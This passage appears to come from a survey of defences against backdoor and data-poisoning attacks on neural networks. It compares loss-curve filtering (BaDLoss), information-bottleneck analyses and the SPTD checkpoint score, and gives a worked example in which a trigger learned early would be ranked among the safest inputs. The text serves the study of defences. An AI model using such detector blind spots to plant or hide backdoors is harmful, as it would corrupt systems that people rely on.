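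BaDLoss, a 2024 method by Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares whole loss curves instead. It removes training examples whose curves look unlike those of a small set known to be clean, so it can in principle catch examples that the network learns unusually slowly as well as unusually fast. They tested it with several attacks poisoning the same training set at once, a setting where many earlier defences did badly. A related 2025 analysis used the information bottleneck, a theory about how much a network's internal features retain about its inputs and labels, and found that different backdoor attacks left different traces during training.

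These findings make it doubtful that all attacks produce the same pattern, but they are only indirect evidence about SPTD. Poisoned examples are in the training set, so the network is trained to fit them, and defenders can compare its output with the label the attacker supplied. SPTD scores new, unlabeled inputs to a network trained on clean data, and it tracks only whether the predicted label changes. With an attack such as PGD, the attacker creates the altered image only after training ends.

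Methods can also rely on opposite warning signs. Anti-Backdoor Learning treats fast learning as suspicious, while SPTD treats late changes as suspicious. Suppose a poisoned network learns the coloured square early and then labels a new image containing it "truck" at every checkpoint except the first. In the earlier example with five checkpoints, that image would have an SPTD score of 0.04, well below the threshold of 0.5, so SPTD would accept it and rank it among the safest inputs. An attack on the finished network alone could instead raise the score to its maximum of 1.20.
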